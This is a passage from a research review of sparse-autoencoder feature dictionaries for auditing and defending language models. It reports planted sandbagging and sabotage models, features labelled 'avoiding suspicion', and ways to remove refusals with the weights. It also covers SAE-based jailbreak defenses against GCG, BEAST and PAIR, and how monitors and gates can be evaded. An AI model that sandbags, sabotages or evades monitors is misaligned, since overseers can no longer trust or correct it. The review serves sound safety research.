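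The same method could easily have led the auditors to report hidden behavior in a model that had none. On the tests, the most active feature in the original Llama had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model hadn't explicitly refused anything. Comparing Cedar with the original Llama helps to rule out such false alarms, but the blue team had no access to the original. It could compare each model only with a smaller trusted one, and features from different models' dictionaries generally don't correspond. To get around this, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes describing the audited model using features from a panel of reference models and separately reporting whatever the panel doesn't cover. Taylor and colleagues remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

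Steering is a more direct test, because changing the right feature should bring back the hidden ability. In a small experiment with the same Llama model, researchers instructed it to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered it with 15 hand-picked features and calculated:

Recovery = (steered accuracy − sandbagged accuracy) / (full accuracy − sandbagged accuracy)

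The best result recovered about 25% of the 43-point gap in accuracy, which corresponds to a rise from 15.6% to about 26%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Steering may therefore have stopped the model from avoiding the right answers without restoring its ability to find them.

The choice of feature also mattered less than one would hope. Some features related to testing or sandbagging worked better than unrelated ones, but a feature for Japanese emoticons had an effect too, and the experiment included no comparison with random directions. Telling the model that it was in real use and not in a test also worked, although this would probably fail on a model that was sandbagging competently.

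Behavioral testing works far better when the misbehavior is visible. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind audit of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic but hadn't trained them to hide it. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor who reviewed the results classified all five models correctly within two hours. The tester's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, and the auditor caught the other two by reading some of the most suspicious transcripts.

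### Features in system cards

Developers also use features to investigate models that nobody has deliberately sabotaged. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a published report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools it tried in its alignment assessment.

In one investigation from that assessment, researchers first used automated behavioral tests and found that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, the correct answer to a calculation was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The team then used SAE features to estimate what had influenced the answer, and found that a feature for numbers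 ending in 91, active before the model called the tool, had more influence than one for the tool's result. The dictionary gave useful support to this explanation, but the researchers had already found the problem through behavioral tests and its likely cause through the NLA.

Later work on Claude Mythos Preview seems to have followed a similar order. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods, that model's dictionary had features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The investigators used attribution to find which features causally affected the model's output, much as OpenAI had done with its misaligned models. Attribution explains a given output, so someone must first notice a response worth investigating.

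In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools add anything to a careful reading of the transcript. They collected unexpected behaviors that nobody had planted, such as a coding error caused by misleading parameter names. For each behavior, an automated investigator changed the prompt in several ways and measured the effect of each change over 30 responses. A separate agent then predicted, without seeing these results, whether a particular change would alter the behavior.

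Agents with an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle predicted no better than agents that saw only the transcript, across two target models and three families of predicting model. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but these were usually already visible in the transcript. The tools' output almost never indicated that one caused the other, so the agents still had to guess.

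Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards don't compare their results with transcript reading. This makes it hard to tell whether a label such as "avoiding suspicion" adds anything to what a reader could already see. Even an accurate label may describe a model's recognition of what it has just done rather than a plan to do it. The researchers recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive. They also note that their test behaviors were mostly simple, and that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have clearer internal signs.

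### Planted behaviors and natural weaknesses

The clearest case of a dictionary leading to a discovery is the AuditBench model that was skeptical of AI regulation. Features also seem to have helped some agents find the hidden objective, but only when the SAE's training text included documents about it. In the sandbagging follow-up and the Opus 4.6 investigation, the researchers already had the answer or a suspicion before they looked at the features. These studies rarely record which tool first gave an auditor the right idea, so we can't calculate how often features lead to discoveries, but they seem to confirm what auditors already know or suspect much more often than they reveal something new.

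Natural weaknesses could be even harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model on one narrow behavior changes a small and fairly interpretable part of its internal activity. A natural problem may be spread more widely. A behavior is also easier to find when the model has trained on documents describing it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on such documents with the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on example conversations with the stronger concealment training. A natural weakness, such as a wording that happens to get past a refusal, usually has no documents describing it, and the model may not represent it as a weakness.

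Players in an auditing game also know what kind of problem to look for. In AuditBench, the agent knows that every model has a planted behavior, and it needs only one correct guess out of ten. Someone searching an ordinary model has to check each lead and can't tell when they have found every problem. The false accusations in the sandbagging game show how easily a person who expects a problem can see one in normal behavior.

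The games may understate how well dictionaries can work. AuditBench and the sandbagging follow-up both used a public dictionary trained on the original Llama, which lacked the planted behaviors, so the dictionary could represent a new behavior only through features it already had. Someone looking for a natural weakness could train a dictionary on the model that has it, although that dictionary might still lack a feature for a rare trigger.

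## What does a dictionary add for someone who already holds the weights?

A feature dictionary adds little for someone who has a model's weights and already knows which behavior interests them. Simpler tools that use the same weights need fewer resources and usually work better. A dictionary could be worth training if it revealed behaviors nobody had thought to look for, but the evidence that it does so is limited.

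### What a dictionary costs

A single small dictionary takes little compute to train. In their study of partly random SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues trained most of their dictionaries on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens of text. Each of these dictionaries had 73,728 features and took about 12 hours to train on one A100, an NVIDIA data-center chip. At the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated, labeling all the features in one would cost about $15.

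The compute needed to train a dictionary varies with its size and the amount of text. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours for a dictionary on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 80 gigabytes of text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in about 17 hours on two chips similar to the A100, which is just over one chip-hour each. Thirty SAEs for Gemma 2 9B took about 60 hours. These dictionaries were probably smaller than Korznikov's, since each took up only 0.3 to 0.4 gigabytes, and training many at once may also have saved time.

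Covering a whole model takes far more compute. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on the layers of Gemma 2, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each. This took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. By a rough calculation, one A100 would need about 140,000 hours, or 16 years, to do that much computation.

Storage was also a major expense. The activations from 8 billion tokens at a single point in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 terabytes, and the team saved more than 20,000 terabytes in total. They stored the activations because they wanted to train many SAEs on them, and storage was at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. Someone who wants only one dictionary can compute the activations during training and store almost nothing.

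Google DeepMind's larger successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for its predecessor, and trained over a trillion parameters. In the technical paper of the same name, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that a good set of dictionaries still takes a lot of resources compared with probes or steering vectors.

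### Public dictionaries and private models

Many people who study open models don't have to pay these costs. Both Gemma Scope collections are free to download and reuse. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen-Scope, with 14 sets of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Neuronpedia lets anyone search the feature descriptions for one of those models, Qwen3.5 9B. Goodfire has published dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and several of the steering and auditing studies used them.

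None of these dictionaries is for a leading commercial model. A feature's direction has meaning only in the activations of the model it came from, so an attacker with a stolen copy of GPT-4o can't use a Gemma dictionary to find which directions to change. At most, the attacker could use it to come up with ideas to test on GPT-4o.

Keeping a dictionary private doesn't stop someone with the weights from training their own. For example, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a third party's set of dictionaries for all 64 layers of an open model. Together they contain about 27 billion numbers, as many as the model. The third party trained each one on only 110 million tokens, all related to coding, so the dictionaries may represent other subjects poorly.

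The same approach is affordable for larger models. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, reading 500 million tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations, or around 220 hours on an A100 running at 40% of its top speed. Training the dictionary adds to this, and one with millions of features would need much more text, but a thief with enough hardware to run the stolen model could probably afford a modest dictionary for one layer. If the developer keeps its own dictionary secret, the thief has to spend some time and money training one, and doesn't get the labels and tests the developer has already paid for.

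### Simpler tools for known behaviors

Here, a behavior is known if someone can name it and collect examples of it. They can then train a probe, compute a difference-in-means direction, or fine-tune the model. Wu and colleagues built the AxBench benchmark to compare such methods with SAEs.

They took 500 feature labels for each of four layers, two in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and two in that of Gemma 2 9B, and treated each label as a concept. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training examples that included it, and the model under test wrote 72 that didn't. All 144 cost less than a cent. The detection test included near misses, such as passages that used a relevant word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction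 and writing fluently, and the researchers combined the three:

Score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
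| Difference-in-means direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs did badly even though every concept was the label of a feature in the dictionary. Poor feature labels explain much of the gap in detection, since using labeled examples to choose the feature raised the SAE score from 0.695 to 0.917. But that method needs the same examples as a probe, and it barely beat a word-count classifier that doesn't use the model at all.

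Better detection didn't lead to better steering. The features chosen with examples steered slightly worse than those chosen by label, and probes were among the best detectors but steered worst of the methods in the table. Prompting steered best, and it doesn't require the weights. But AxBench mostly tests control over topics. Wu and colleagues note that the labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, so the scores don't show how well each method would control refusal or deception.

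### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a property more relevant to safety. They trained probes and SAE-based classifiers to recognize harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some of the prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for the words in it.

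An ordinary linear probe did better on unfamiliar prompts than classifiers built on SAE features, with an AUROC of about 0.999. The team had expected the reverse, because a classifier with only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The best single SAE feature could not even separate the training prompts properly. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

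Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded relevant information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the originals. This is a serious failure because harmful intent is among the concepts a guide to a model's weaknesses most needs to cover. The team couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept or whether "harmful intent" is too loose a mixture of ideas to have its own feature. Because of this and similar work by others, they gave SAE research a lower priority.

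The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one respect. Early on, the team noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before the final comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited from a correction they had made with the SAE's help.

### A wider test of probing

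A single task might suit SAEs badly, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or identifying the sport an athlete plays. They ran the tests on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

They measured whether adding SAEs to a toolkit of five standard methods improved its results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on a validation set, then scored it on separate test data. Otherwise, anyone who tried many SAEs and reported the best test result would find some that beat a probe by luck. With plenty of training data, an SAE did best on validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test score.

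SAEs had a better chance of helping when data was poor, so the team also cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half the examples. On average, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions. When the test data differed from the training data, such as when it was in another language, SAE-based classifiers often did worse than ordinary ones.

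These results apply to the SAEs available at the time. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same team, leaves open the possibility that a future kind of SAE will be more useful. For someone with the weights today, a probe is the better first choice for any property they can collect examples of.

### Choosing better features

Some of the poor steering results reflect a poor choice of features. Arad and colleagues found that steering works much better with features that strongly affect the output. They tested only one feature at a time and only in the Gemma 2 family.

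Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further by replacing the usual labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active through much of the text in posts with that tag but rarely active in other posts. They discarded features with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

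Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features brought the AxBench score for several forums up to about the level of LoRA, but still below prompting. This is good evidence that AxBench understated what SAE features can do. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from the whole dictionary, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests the concepts were easier.

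When Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering features by their effect, steering got only slightly worse, so most of the improvement seems to have come from matching features to tags. That matching requires thousands of examples that people have already sorted by topic, so it gives up an SAE's main advantage over a probe, which is that nobody has to name the concept first. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* has a similar limitation. It reports that features whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well, but a researcher needs the probe to find those features.

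### Removing refusal without a dictionary

Refusal is a known behavior, and someone who holds the weights can remove it from a private copy without training an SAE, either by ordinary fine-tuning or by erasing the difference-in-means direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the extra risk from their own steering method insignificant compared with standard fine-tuning.

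Methods that use features have generally been less effective or taken more work, since researchers had to test many features or find a separate set for each prompt. The studies used different models and tests, so the methods can't be ranked exactly, but the results give no reason to prefer a dictionary for this purpose.

The feature studies are more valuable for explaining how refusal works, which might help someone design an attack on the deployed model. But simpler tools can also guide the search for an attack, as Graham and colleagues showed with a probe.

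### Behaviors nobody thought to test for

The best argument for dictionaries is that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) points out that detection and steering both start from a concept the researcher already has. On this view, the negative results are weak evidence about whether SAEs are good at discovery. Wu and colleagues partly agree, noting that their better-performing methods require concepts to be known in advance and suggesting that the two approaches could complement each other.

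However, "unknown" can describe the cause of a failure or the failure itself. In one of the paper's examples, a health researcher has a record of patients' outcomes and uses an SAE to find unexpected concepts that predict them. Similarly, a weight holder could record whether a model complied with each of many requests and look for features that predict compliance. That might reveal an unexpected cause of a known failure. It couldn't reveal a kind of failure that nobody had recorded, because there would be no outcome to compare the features with.

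Most of the successes so far involve finding an unknown cause rather than an unknown behavior. OpenAI's team already knew that their fine-tuned models misbehaved when they found the toxic persona feature. Smith and colleagues had labeled their prompts as harmful or harmless before they found the flaw through the question-mark feature. The AuditBench case of a model skeptical of AI regulation is closer to discovering an unknown behavior. However, the agent had been told that the model had a hidden behavior, and text-only methods found that behavior more often.

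Simpler methods sometimes lead to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in datasets by looking at SAE features, then got similar results by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of general text and reading the passages it scored highest. If a probe trained to detect harmful prompts gives its highest scores to unrelated passages without question marks, a reader can spot the problem without a dictionary. Training the probe still requires labeled examples, so this method is an alternative to SAEs only for finding unknown causes.

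Searching a large dictionary for unknown causes also produces many false leads. If someone tests 73,728 features for a link with compliance and accepts any result that would arise by chance 1 time in 1,000, about 74 unrelated features will pass. Repeating the test on new prompts would remove nearly all of them, but it would keep features that predict compliance for uninteresting reasons, such as a cooking feature that is active on harmless requests. To rule those out, the weight holder has to change the input or the feature and see whether the behavior changes.

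A dictionary can at least show which subjects the existing tests have missed, even when nobody has recorded a failure there. Alibaba Cloud describes using Qwen-Scope to find features for toxic text that were rarely or never active in a dataset, and then generating new examples to activate them. A developer could use a list of such features to decide what to test next. An untested subject isn't necessarily a weakness, though, and the list can include only features that the SAE has learned. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests with artificial data, SAEs learned mostly the common features.

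McDougall and colleagues, who developed Gemma Scope 2, the largest public collection of SAEs, also treat discovery as unproven. They list finding new jailbreaks, detecting hidden goals and measuring what SAEs miss among the open problems it may help with. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures, despite their own negative results. A small dictionary takes less than a day of computing on one chip, so someone with the weights might reasonably try one even if the chance of finding something new is low. Most of the work would then be checking the results.

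## Can defenders use the same features to close the weaknesses?

A developer can edit the activations of a deployed model, which outside attackers can't do. If amplifying a set of features makes the model harder to jailbreak, the developer can apply that edit to every conversation. Three studies from 2026 tested defenses built from SAEs, and each made open models more resistant to jailbreaks. However, the defenses usually made the models less capable. In one of the studies, an ordinary content filter gave more protection than the SAE, with modest drawbacks.

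### Reversing what a jailbreak changes

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, describe CC-Delta, a defense that finds the features a jailbreak changes and pushes them back. It relies on the fact that many jailbreaks are wrappers, which keep the harmful request word for word and surround it with other text, such as a role-playing scenario. The method has four steps:

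1. Run a harmful request through the model alone, then inside a wrapper. Average each feature's strength over the words of the request, ignoring the wrapper's own words, and subtract the wrapped average from the plain one.
2. Repeat this for 2,020 pairs. Drop any feature that differs in more than 95% of them, since it probably responds to the format of the wrappers. Use a statistical test to keep only features that shift consistently in one direction.
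3. Rank the remaining features by the size of their median difference divided by its standard deviation.
4. While the model runs, add the average difference back for the top-ranked features, multiplied by a chosen strength.

The ranking favors reliable changes over occasional large ones. If one feature's differences are 4, 5 and 6, its score is 5 / 0.82, or about 6.1. Another feature with differences of 0, 5 and 20 has the same median but scores only 5 / 8.5, or about 0.6.

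The last step amounts to a very simple edit:

x′ = x + sDΔ

Here Δ holds the average difference for each chosen feature and zero for all the others, D holds the features' directions, and s is the strength. None of these depends on what the user writes, so the developer can calculate sDΔ once and add it to each activation as an ordinary steering vector. The developer needs the SAE only to choose this vector. Running the SAE on every token took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the vector.

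Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four chat models with twelve jailbreaks. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. They also measured accuracy on MMLU exam questions, fluency, and instruction-following on IFEval. The table shows the safest settings at which none of these three measures fell by more than 10 points. Ordinary steering adds the average difference between whole activations, without an SAE. The reminder is a request that the model behave responsibly, and the filter is OpenAI's moderation service, applied to users' prompts.

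| Model | No defense | CC-Delta | Ordinary steering | Reminder | Filter | IFEval score, before and after CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 | 65.7 → 56.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 | 81.1 → 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 | 84.5 → 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 | 80.2 → 72.8 |

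CC-Delta was safer than ordinary steering in every model, although the difference in Gemma 2 9B was negligible. The reminder was safer than CC-Delta in Llama and didn't lower the IFEval score for instruction-following. The filter was safest in every model, but the researchers didn't measure how many harmless requests it blocked. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model to stay safe while its activations are disturbed, also beat CC-Delta in Qwen. It reached a safety score of 79.5 and lowered the IFEval score by only 3.7 points. In the other three models it was safer still, but the IFEval score fell by 21 to 67 points.

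CC-Delta can be safer than the filter if the developer accepts larger losses. With no limit on those losses, its safety score exceeded 98 in all four models, but fluency fell below 20%, so the high scores came mainly from the models writing nonsense.

At the settings in the table, CC-Delta lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 2.6 points, far less than the drop O'Brien and colleagues saw when they clamped a single refusal feature. It lowered instruction-following more, by 7 to 9 points. Instruction-following fell roughly linearly as safety improved, which may be because a wrapper is itself a set of instructions. Making a model less obedient to wrappers could easily make it less obedient to ordinary users too, though the study didn't test this explanation.

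The best evidence for using a dictionary comes from attacks that were absent from training. Seven of the twelve jailbreaks were in this group, and six of those rewrite the request completely, so the matching method couldn't have used them. CC-Delta defended against the seven better than ordinary steering did in all four models. On attacks included in training, ordinary steering was better in Gemma 2 9B.

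Assogba and colleagues also tested the method in Llama with parts removed. The trade-off between safety and ability got worse when they compared whole prompts instead of matching words, and when they skipped the statistical test. When they matched words but steered without an SAE, safety no longer improved. So the SAE made the selection possible, at least in that model.

The researchers deliberately ignored the features' labels. In Llama, the labels of the top 25 features covered subjects such as free speech, musicians, healthy drinks and Java programming. All 25 features were weaker inside the wrappers, and only six were ever active there. This fits earlier evidence that jailbreaks weaken features the model needs for refusal. However, the method covers only the words of the request, so it would miss any feature that activates on the wrapper's own words.

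### Blocking the harmful answer and adding a refusal

Effective steering with CC-Delta often required tens to hundreds of features. *REINS*, published in August 2026, describes a defense that uses far fewer but chooses some of them separately for each prompt. The model starts an answer that the user doesn't see. Attribution then identifies the features that most support this opening, and the defense ablates them. At the start of the reply only, the defense also amplifies a few features that are more active in refusals than in neutral or harmful answers.

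The researchers built GUISE, a set of 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks. They revised the prompts until Qwen3.5-4B-Base answered about 90% of them harmfully, and kept a third of the set for testing. The last column of the table gives the share of multiple-choice exam answers that changed, whether for better or worse.

| Defense | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | Broken output | Exam answers changed |
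|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Random features ablated | 90.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Method adapted from O'Brien | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 6.2% |
| Features correlated with refusal | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 26.4% |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Counting broken output separately is a strength of this study because it shows that most of the improvement came from refusals. Two other judge models gave similar results, with harmful answers at 20.0% and 25.3%. The two halves of the method had different effects when used alone. Ablation mostly turned harmful answers into harmless ones that weren't refusals, while turning up refusal features produced more refusals but left many harmful answers.

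The random control tests only the ablation, since the researchers didn't also turn up random features by a comparable amount. Doing so could easily break a model's output, but it probably wouldn't produce clear refusals 64% of the time. The comparison with O'Brien's method is less convincing because O'Brien and colleagues turned up refusal features, whereas the adapted version turns down features that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

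The main experiments used base models, so they show that features can add refusals to a model that rarely refuses, but not that they can repair a gap in a well-trained model. In a smaller test on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, no method reduced the rate of harmful answers below 51.7%.

The gate switches the defense on only when a prompt's average feature activity resembles that of known harmful prompts. REINS lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.0% to 45.4% without the gate, but only to 49.9% with it. The gate can therefore prevent most of the loss of accuracy, but the defense then depends on the gate detecting harmful prompts.

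### Running the model through a dictionary

An SAE can also work as a defense without anyone choosing features. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, placed public SAEs inside running models, so each model continued from the rebuilt activation x̂ instead of the original x. This removes whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, which may include part of the signal an attack depends on.

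The tests covered six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and two attacks that add a string of tokens to a harmful request. GCG improves the string using the model's gradients, and BEAST searches for one using the model's predicted probabilities. With the SAE in place, GCG's median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05%, and BEAST's fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

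The SAE gave more protection when it kept fewer features active per token. In Gemma 2 9B, strings optimized against the undefended model succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features and 21.2% of the time with about 310. The SAE's position mattered even more. The same kind of attack succeeded 77.3% of the time without an SAE, 0.9% with one in an early layer, and 51.4% with one in a late layer.

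But the SAE can also discard information that the model needs in order to refuse. With an SAE in that early layer, Gemma complied with 12.2% of harmful requests that had no attack string, more than without the SAE. In Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE in a late layer raised the compliance rate for such requests to 23.9%. A developer who measured only resistance to attack strings would miss this new weakness.

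Results on 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts depended on how success was measured. The average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% with one classifier and from 44.8% to 41.4% with another. A third measure, based on stock refusal phrases, showed no meaningful change.

Developers who run a model through a downloaded dictionary also have to trust the file. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can tamper with a dictionary so that using it changes the model's behavior.

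### Attackers who know about the defense

A defense can do well against old attacks and fail once attackers start working around it. The three studies differ greatly in how much they let the attacker learn.

The REINS researchers wrote the GUISE prompts against an undefended model, and the three other sets of harmful requests they used were already public. These tests measure whether the defense works on new prompts, but not whether it withstands attempts to defeat it.

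Assogba and colleagues also tested CC-Delta against PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a model rewrites a request up to 20 times in response to the target's replies. The attacking model has no description of the defense and can't inspect the target's activations. The table gives safety scores at two limits on how far any measure of ability could fall. Here the filter checks the model's answers.

| Model | No defense | CC-Delta, 10-point limit | Ordinary steering, 10-point limit | CC-Delta, 25-point limit | Ordinary steering, 25-point limit | Filter |
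|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 21.8 | 34.1 | 22.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 21.1 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 41.3 |

CC-Delta did better than ordinary steering throughout. But it was weak at the 10-point limit, where the filter beat it in every model. It clearly beat the filter in three of the four models only when the researchers allowed losses of up to 25 points. A developer could use both methods, and Assogba and colleagues consider them complementary.

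CC-Delta adds a fixed vector, so an attacker with a copy of the weights and that vector could run the defended model privately and optimize inputs against it. An attacker with only the weights could build a similar vector from public jailbreaks and their own dictionary. None of the thirteen attacks in the study worked this way.

Saiyed and colleagues come closest to testing a fully informed attacker, because GCG could follow gradients through the inserted SAE. However, the paper describes its main result inconsistently. According to the text and a table, the fall from 55.0% to 19.05% was measured with strings optimized against the defended model, but according to a figure caption, the strings were carried over from the undefended model. The result would be much stronger evidence of security if the strings were optimized against the defended model.

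The attack may also have stopped too early. The main test allowed 500 steps of optimization, and Saiyed and colleagues compared this with 1,500 steps in a follow-up on 50 prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, strings optimized against the defended model broke the undefended one 24% of the time after 500 steps and 64% after 1,500, so the search was evidently still making progress at 500. The researchers discuss the longer runs without giving the strings' success rate on the defended model itself, which is the figure a developer most needs.

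Some researchers argue that the SAE changes the model's internal representation and doesn't just hide useful gradients from the attacker. BEAST, an attack that doesn't use gradients, was also less effective against the defense, which supports this argument. But BEAST and the gradient-based attack are both general-purpose searches, and someone who understood the defense might design a search specifically for it.

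### What a feature-based monitor can miss

A monitor reads the model's features without changing them and raises an alarm or stops the answer when certain features become active. It can't respond to anything the dictionary leaves out. With the toy dictionary, a monitor watching the French feature would have missed the French, while a probe reading the third number directly could have detected it.

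Absorption causes the same problem when a specialized fraud feature activates instead of the general one being monitored. A monitor can also fail when its features usually work. Li and colleagues could switch off most of the features they targeted by changing a single token.

These failures are hard to notice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that when a monitor's features stop tracking the right concept, it may miss dangerous activity without producing any error. They also describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behavior, finds none that cause deception, and wrongly concludes that the model is safer, when features with harmless descriptions could still be responsible. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, the features that broke the most refusals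 did have harmless labels.

The REINS gate, a feature-based monitor, opened for 99.3% of harmful test prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones in the 4-billion-parameter model. The test conditions were favorable because the harmful prompts came from the same set as those used to calibrate the gate. Harmful prompts disguised in a new way might get past it more often. An attacker who knew about the gate could also try to keep it closed, which would disable the whole defense.

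If the gate alerted a person each time it opened, even this low error rate could produce mostly false alarms. If 1,000 of a million prompts were harmful, the gate would open for 993 of those and about 35,000 harmless ones, so roughly 97% of alerts would be false. The gate might open for a smaller share of harmless prompts in ordinary use, because some of the harmless test prompts closely resembled harmful ones. False alarms matter less when the gate only switches on extra protection.

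Barez and colleagues recommend combining internal monitors with other safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but could miss 10% if both failed on the same attacks. Two SAEs of the same design tend to miss the same rare features, so a feature-based monitor combined with a filter on the model's answers would probably give more protection than two feature-based monitors.

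### Should developers publish their dictionaries?

If attackers know which features a monitor tracks, they may be able to write inputs that leave those features inactive. Barez and colleagues describe this as a risk of publishing safety-relevant features. They add that a published account of how a model refuses could help someone with access to the model avoid triggering refusals. They advise researchers to weigh this harm before releasing details, withhold those details when necessary, and work with the developer to fix a deployed model's problems before making them public.

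They nevertheless reject the conclusion that interpretability research should be secret. Publication lets outsiders check results, repeat experiments and find failures that might otherwise go unnoticed. They also recommend testing each safeguard against adversaries who know exactly how it works. A monitor that passes such a test doesn't depend on secrecy. A monitor that fails might still stop casual attackers, but a thief who copied the weights might well have copied the monitor too.

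*REINS SAE*, the download page for the REINS dictionaries, links to a code repository with the settings used in the paper. Attackers can use this material to study the defense, but independent researchers can also use it to run the informed attacks that the original study left out.

Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen-Scope, released its dictionaries openly, with model cards that prohibit certain uses and include a termination clause. Alibaba Cloud also invites the public to try the dictionaries and share new uses for them. The terms could deter a company that has a reputation to protect or wants to keep its license. They offer almost no protection against an anonymous user who has already downloaded the files, and none against someone who trains a separate dictionary.

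A developer could also publish a dictionary without the features that have alarming labels. This would make casual misuse slightly harder, but it would leave in harmlessly labeled features that can break refusals. It also wouldn't stop someone with the model's weights from finding a refusal direction without a dictionary, and it would deprive outside researchers of the features they most need to check.

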